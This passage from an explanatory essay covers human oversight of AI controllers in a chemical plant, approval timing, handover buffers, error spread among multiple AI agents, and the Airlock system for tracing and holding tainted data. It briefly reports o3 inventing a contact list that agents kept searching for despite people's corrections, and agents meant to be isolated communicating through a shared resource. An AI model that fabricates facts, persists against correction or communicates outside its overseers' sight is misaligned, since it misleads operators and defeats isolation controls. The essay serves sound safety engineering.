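If the AI mistakenly stops the column's feed where there is no tank, the tubes run dry in 5 minutes. Operators need 40 minutes to respond, so they can't prevent this by watching the AI and stepping in when something looks wrong. Requiring an operator's approval before a command acts could prevent it, provided the operator recognises the command as bad.

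But requiring approval also delays good commands. Suppose a pump fails, the AI proposes cutting the heat 2 minutes later, and the tubes run dry 5 minutes after the failure. If an operator takes 10 minutes to review the proposal, approval comes 7 minutes too late. With an hour of stored feed, the process safety time is 65 minutes, and the same review leaves 53 minutes to act. In a nuclear plant, ONR's 30-minute principle would rule out relying on approval in the case without stored feed.

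Plants can avoid some of this conflict by requiring approval for only some commands. An AI might be allowed to cut the column's heat without approval but need permission to raise it. Engineers still have to check which direction is safe for each valve. At Browns Ferry, for example, closing the steam valves made cooling harder.

An AI that proposes new settings every five minutes produces 96 proposals in an eight-hour shift, and reviewing them at three minutes each takes almost five hours. Operators would have more time for each decision if the guard handled routine changes automatically and left only larger or unusual ones for them to review.

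### Leaving the plant in a state that others can take over

Conventional control can fail after taking over from the AI if the plant's buffers are too low. If the AI has cut the tank's stock to 5 m³, the column runs out of feed in 10 minutes, and its tubes run dry 5 minutes later. Operators who need 40 minutes can't prevent this, even if they know the manual procedure well.

The guard can protect the buffer as well as the equipment. The tubes run dry 5 minutes after the feed is lost, so the operators need at least 35 minutes of stock, or 17.5 m³ at the normal rate. A guard that keeps the AI from drawing the tank below 20 m³ during normal operation would leave them a 5-minute margin. If the reactor stopped, the column could then use that reserve while the operators worked.

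Staff also need to practice the switch to the conventional controller. A controller that has stood idle for a year may start from old valve positions and cause a sudden jump, so it should first copy the current ones. Its settings may also no longer suit the plant. Staff can check for both problems by taking over at planned times, first with ample stock and a steady process, and later near the limits that the guard permits. They should measure how long the handover takes and use that time to set the guard's switching point.

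## Can AI agents be isolated from one another's errors?

A run-time guard checks the commands of one AI controller. The guard protects a plant less well when several AI agents share the work, because an agent can stay within its own limits and still act on another agent's mistake.

Suppose one agent in the example plant reads the gauges and writes a summary to a shared file. A second plans production from the file, and a third sets the column's feed and heat. The first agent records the tank's stock as 50 m³ when it is really 5 m³. The second plans 100 minutes at full rate, the third carries out the plan, and the tank runs out after 10 minutes, even though all three agents stayed within their permissions.

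*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model to look it up. Claude created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The false belief spread through the file without anyone sending a message, and the mix of models did not stop it.

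### How far errors spread in experiments

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave false information to groups of agents answering questions that required facts from several documents. When all the agents that read the shared input received the same false information, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without false information but still lost 21 to 33 points when its agents received the same false information.

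In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced one false claim into a group of agents and measured what share of them came to rely on it.

| How the agents communicate | Share that adopted the claim |
|---|---|
| Through a central agent | 100% |
| Freely with one another | 98% |
| In layers, one after another | 92% |
| In layers, with some sideways links | 82% |

Their model resembles the branching process for cascades. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to a given reader with probability β, and drops it with probability δ. If every agent reads *k* others, the claim spreads at first when

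*k* × β > δ.

For agents that communicate freely, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so the claim would spread even if each agent read only one other agent. Agents would have to drop false claims about 15 times as often to prevent this. Xie and colleagues also built software that traces where each claim came from, and report that it prevented the final spread in at least 89% of runs.

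Adding an agent to check the others may help less than it seems. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They also cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that agents using the same model tend to fail together. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes scoring every output along a chain of agents to show where false content grows or shrinks.

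Most of these experiments measure answers to questions, so the percentages may not apply to agents that control equipment.

### Limiting what each agent may do

The simplest precaution is to give each agent only the permissions its task requires. In the example plant, the agent that writes the summary does not need to move valves. Pan and colleagues recommend checking every important action against the original authorisation, because permissions can become unclear as agents delegate work to one another. They cite experiments in which violations became more common as delegation grew deeper in some hierarchies, even though the agents completed more tasks.

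Checks on the data can catch some errors too. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange structured forms instead of free text, so that software can reject incomplete ones. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, argue for checkpoints that keep a planner from using a model's output until the output passes tests, though they offer no measurements. A form would reveal a missing stock figure, but it would not reveal that a figure of 50 m³ for a 60 m³ tank was wrong, because that value is plausible.

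Permissions can't solve this problem, because the third agent needs to control the feed and heat to do its job. Once that agent has read the wrong figure, the operators can block the first agent, stop all the agents, or find out which agents used the figure and hold only their actions.

### How Airlock traces and holds bad data

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes a system that takes the last approach. A local program on each computer relays the agents' messages, files and commands, and logs them in order. An agent that delegates a task can pass on only permissions it already has. A central program combines the logs into a record of who used which data and when.

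When an alert identifies a bad output, Airlock marks that output as tainted. It then marks every task that used the output, every task that used those tasks' results, and so on. Airlock does not mark an agent that read a file before the error entered it. Unless a task declares which inputs it used, Airlock treats everything the task received as used.

Airlock can then respond in two ways. Full quarantine pauses every tainted task and holds its files and pending actions. The other method, a minimum cut, looks for the least disruptive way to separate the bad data from the actions that need protection. It maps the tasks now running, the actions they could take next, and the switches that could block each path. Every switch has a cost, an estimate of the healthy work it would stop. The program chooses the set of switches that

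minimises total cost, while leaving no path from the bad data to a protected action.

Suppose the wrong stock figure has reached three agents that can all raise the column's heat through one gateway. Removing that permission carries a penalty of 1 per agent, or 3 in total. If closing the gateway to heat commands carries a penalty of 2, the program closes the gateway. If that penalty is 5 because many healthy agents also need the gateway, the program removes the three permissions instead. A bad penalty estimate can waste work, but it can't let a faulty action through, because every acceptable cut blocks all the paths.

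The agents keep working during the calculation, so Airlock applies a cut first and, when time is short, may hold more than it needs to. Once each computer has confirmed and the logs have caught up, it releases whatever it safely can. Zhan, Forough and colleagues prove that no tainted action can reach protected equipment after this confirmation, assuming that the alert names the true source and that every action passes through the system.

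### The lamp test

In one test, a planning agent gave a household assistant a device schedule containing an error. The assistant answered users' questions and sometimes switched a desk lamp. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices without reading the schedule. An alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By then, the assistant had typically sent seven faulty lamp commands. The table shows what happened after the alert, averaged over five runs for each response.

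| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Replies affected by the error | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the faulty output had no effect because the assistant had already stored the schedule in its memory. Both Airlock methods stopped the lamp commands while the automation continued. But stopping the team worked as well as full quarantine, so this test alone doesn't show that tracing is worth the effort. The minimum cut let the assistant keep replying, but none of its replies were correct because Airlock does not repair an agent's memory.

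If the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the output worked best. It prevented every faulty lamp command and kept all 45 replies correct. Airlock also prevented the faulty commands but averaged 9 correct replies, because each method blocked the schedule in time in only one of five runs.

### Larger tests

The preprint reports 1,832 runs on a test network, 161 runs of a physical smart-home system with language models, and 24,266 simulation records. The main comparison on the test network supports tracing more strongly. In that comparison, seven agents shared work across three sites, and each response had 54 runs.

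| Response | Runs with no faulty action after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the source's future links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the source's team | 15 | 99% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Stop everything downstream | 54 | 38% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 54 | 100% |

Stopping a team usually failed to contain the error because it had already reached other teams. Even 54 successes in 54 runs are consistent with a failure rate of about 5%, by the usual statistical test.

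Most of the benefit seems to come from the record of data use rather than the minimum cut. A simpler version, which held tainted files and actions without pausing any agents, also succeeded in all 54 runs and kept 94% of healthy work. In matched runs, the difference between quarantine and the minimum cut was small enough to be due to chance. The cut was clearly better only when tainted agents kept starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions as fast as the test allowed. In that case, it kept all the healthy work, while quarantine kept 54%.

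With existing tools for managing agents, reliably stopping faulty actions meant losing work or repeating actions. In Google's A2A software, cancelling only the faulty agent stopped all faulty actions in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent stopped them in all 42 but preserved none of the work that was at risk. Returning to an earlier saved state in another tool, LangGraph, succeeded in all 18 runs but repeated 25 external actions. Repeating a command to a lamp is harmless, but adding a batch of reactant twice may be dangerous.

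In the 161 smart-home runs, agents used a shared calendar to prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby. Whenever the calendar contained a false booking, the model that read the calendar accepted the booking. In runs without Airlock, the agents then sent wrong lamp commands and announcements. With Airlock, none took effect after the alert, and an independent record confirmed that none of the 704 lamp commands Airlock held had changed a lamp. When the false booking reached the main planner, quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the minimum cut let the assistant answer five correctly. The assistant did better here than in the lamp test because the error concerned only one room.

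### The race between a hold and a physical action

A hold works only if it arrives before the faulty command takes effect. When choosing a cut, Airlock counts a switch as useful only if

time now + planning allowance + control delay < earliest time of the action.

The allowance is 0.05 seconds and the normal delay setting is 0.4 seconds. In the lamp test, the first faulty command that Airlock could still prevent came 7.6 seconds after the alert, which left plenty of time for the hold. But if a command would open the column's heating valve in 3 seconds and the control delay had grown to 4.4 seconds, the hold would arrive almost 1.5 seconds late, so Airlock would need a switch that acts sooner.

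Delays grow when a network is busy. At the busiest site, the slowest 1% of control commands took at least about 2.3 seconds. When Zhan, Forough and colleagues added a 4-second delay, a version that ignored deadlines let a faulty action through in one of 12 runs, while the normal version let none through. One run is too few to show a reliable difference.

Late logs were a bigger problem. In a test with 63 agents, the central program could not keep up, and in the largest arrangement it typically received entries 52 to 91 seconds late. In 21 of 22 runs, at least one faulty action followed the alert. Airlock never wrongly reported that it had contained the error, but by the time it had identified the agents that used the bad data, some had already acted. The simulation had predicted success in every run at 32 sites because it assumed that logs arrive instantly, but all ten real runs at that size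 failed.

It would help here if every command to raise production took effect only after a ten-minute wait, because a log entry that arrived 90 seconds late would still leave more than eight minutes to hold the command. Commands that can't wait need protection that doesn't depend on tracing, such as the column's independent safety system.

### From lamps to a chemical plant

In most of the tests, the alert given to Airlock identified the faulty output. In 36 runs where the alert identified only a later symptom, Airlock and two simpler versions stopped all faulty actions in 27. In the other nine, the error had also spread along branches that the symptom did not reveal. Airlock's built-in detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which agents exceeded their permissions or time limits, but they would not catch a wrong stock figure, which violates neither. The plant would still need another check for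 that, such as comparing the tank's level with its inflow and outflow.

Tracing can also hold back too much work. In a trial with three AI coding agents, three outdated pieces of text led Airlock to mark 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as tainted. This happened because Airlock records what an agent has read, but not whether the reading changed its work. In a plant where every agent reads the same status file, one error in that file could cause them all to be marked as tainted.

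Airlock treats holding a command as safe, which is true for a lamp but not always for a plant. If the reactor stops and Airlock holds the command to cut the column's heat, the heater tubes will burn out. Engineers would have to decide what each valve should do during a hold, and in many cases hand control to a simple baseline controller. A hold also can't reverse a physical change that has already begun, so if the heating valve is already open, something still has to close it.

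### Paths that nobody declared

Zhan, Forough and colleagues exclude agents that adapt their behaviour to evade the system, and their proof covers only the paths that Airlock controls. In the July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which the preprint cites, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another communicated through a shared resource.

Any place where one agent can write and another can read is a path between them, whether or not it appears on the design drawings. The shaft seal on the *Dauntless Colocotronis* was a similar path between the oil tank and the engine room, though nobody had thought of it as one. To establish that agents are isolated, engineers therefore have to list everything each agent can read or change, including storage, accounts and software services, and look for overlaps, rather than check only the messages the agents are supposed to exchange. They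 can then remove each overlap or route it through a gateway that logs its use. They can test the result by placing a harmless marker in one agent's files and checking whether it turns up in another's, much as they would put dye in a pipe to find a leak.
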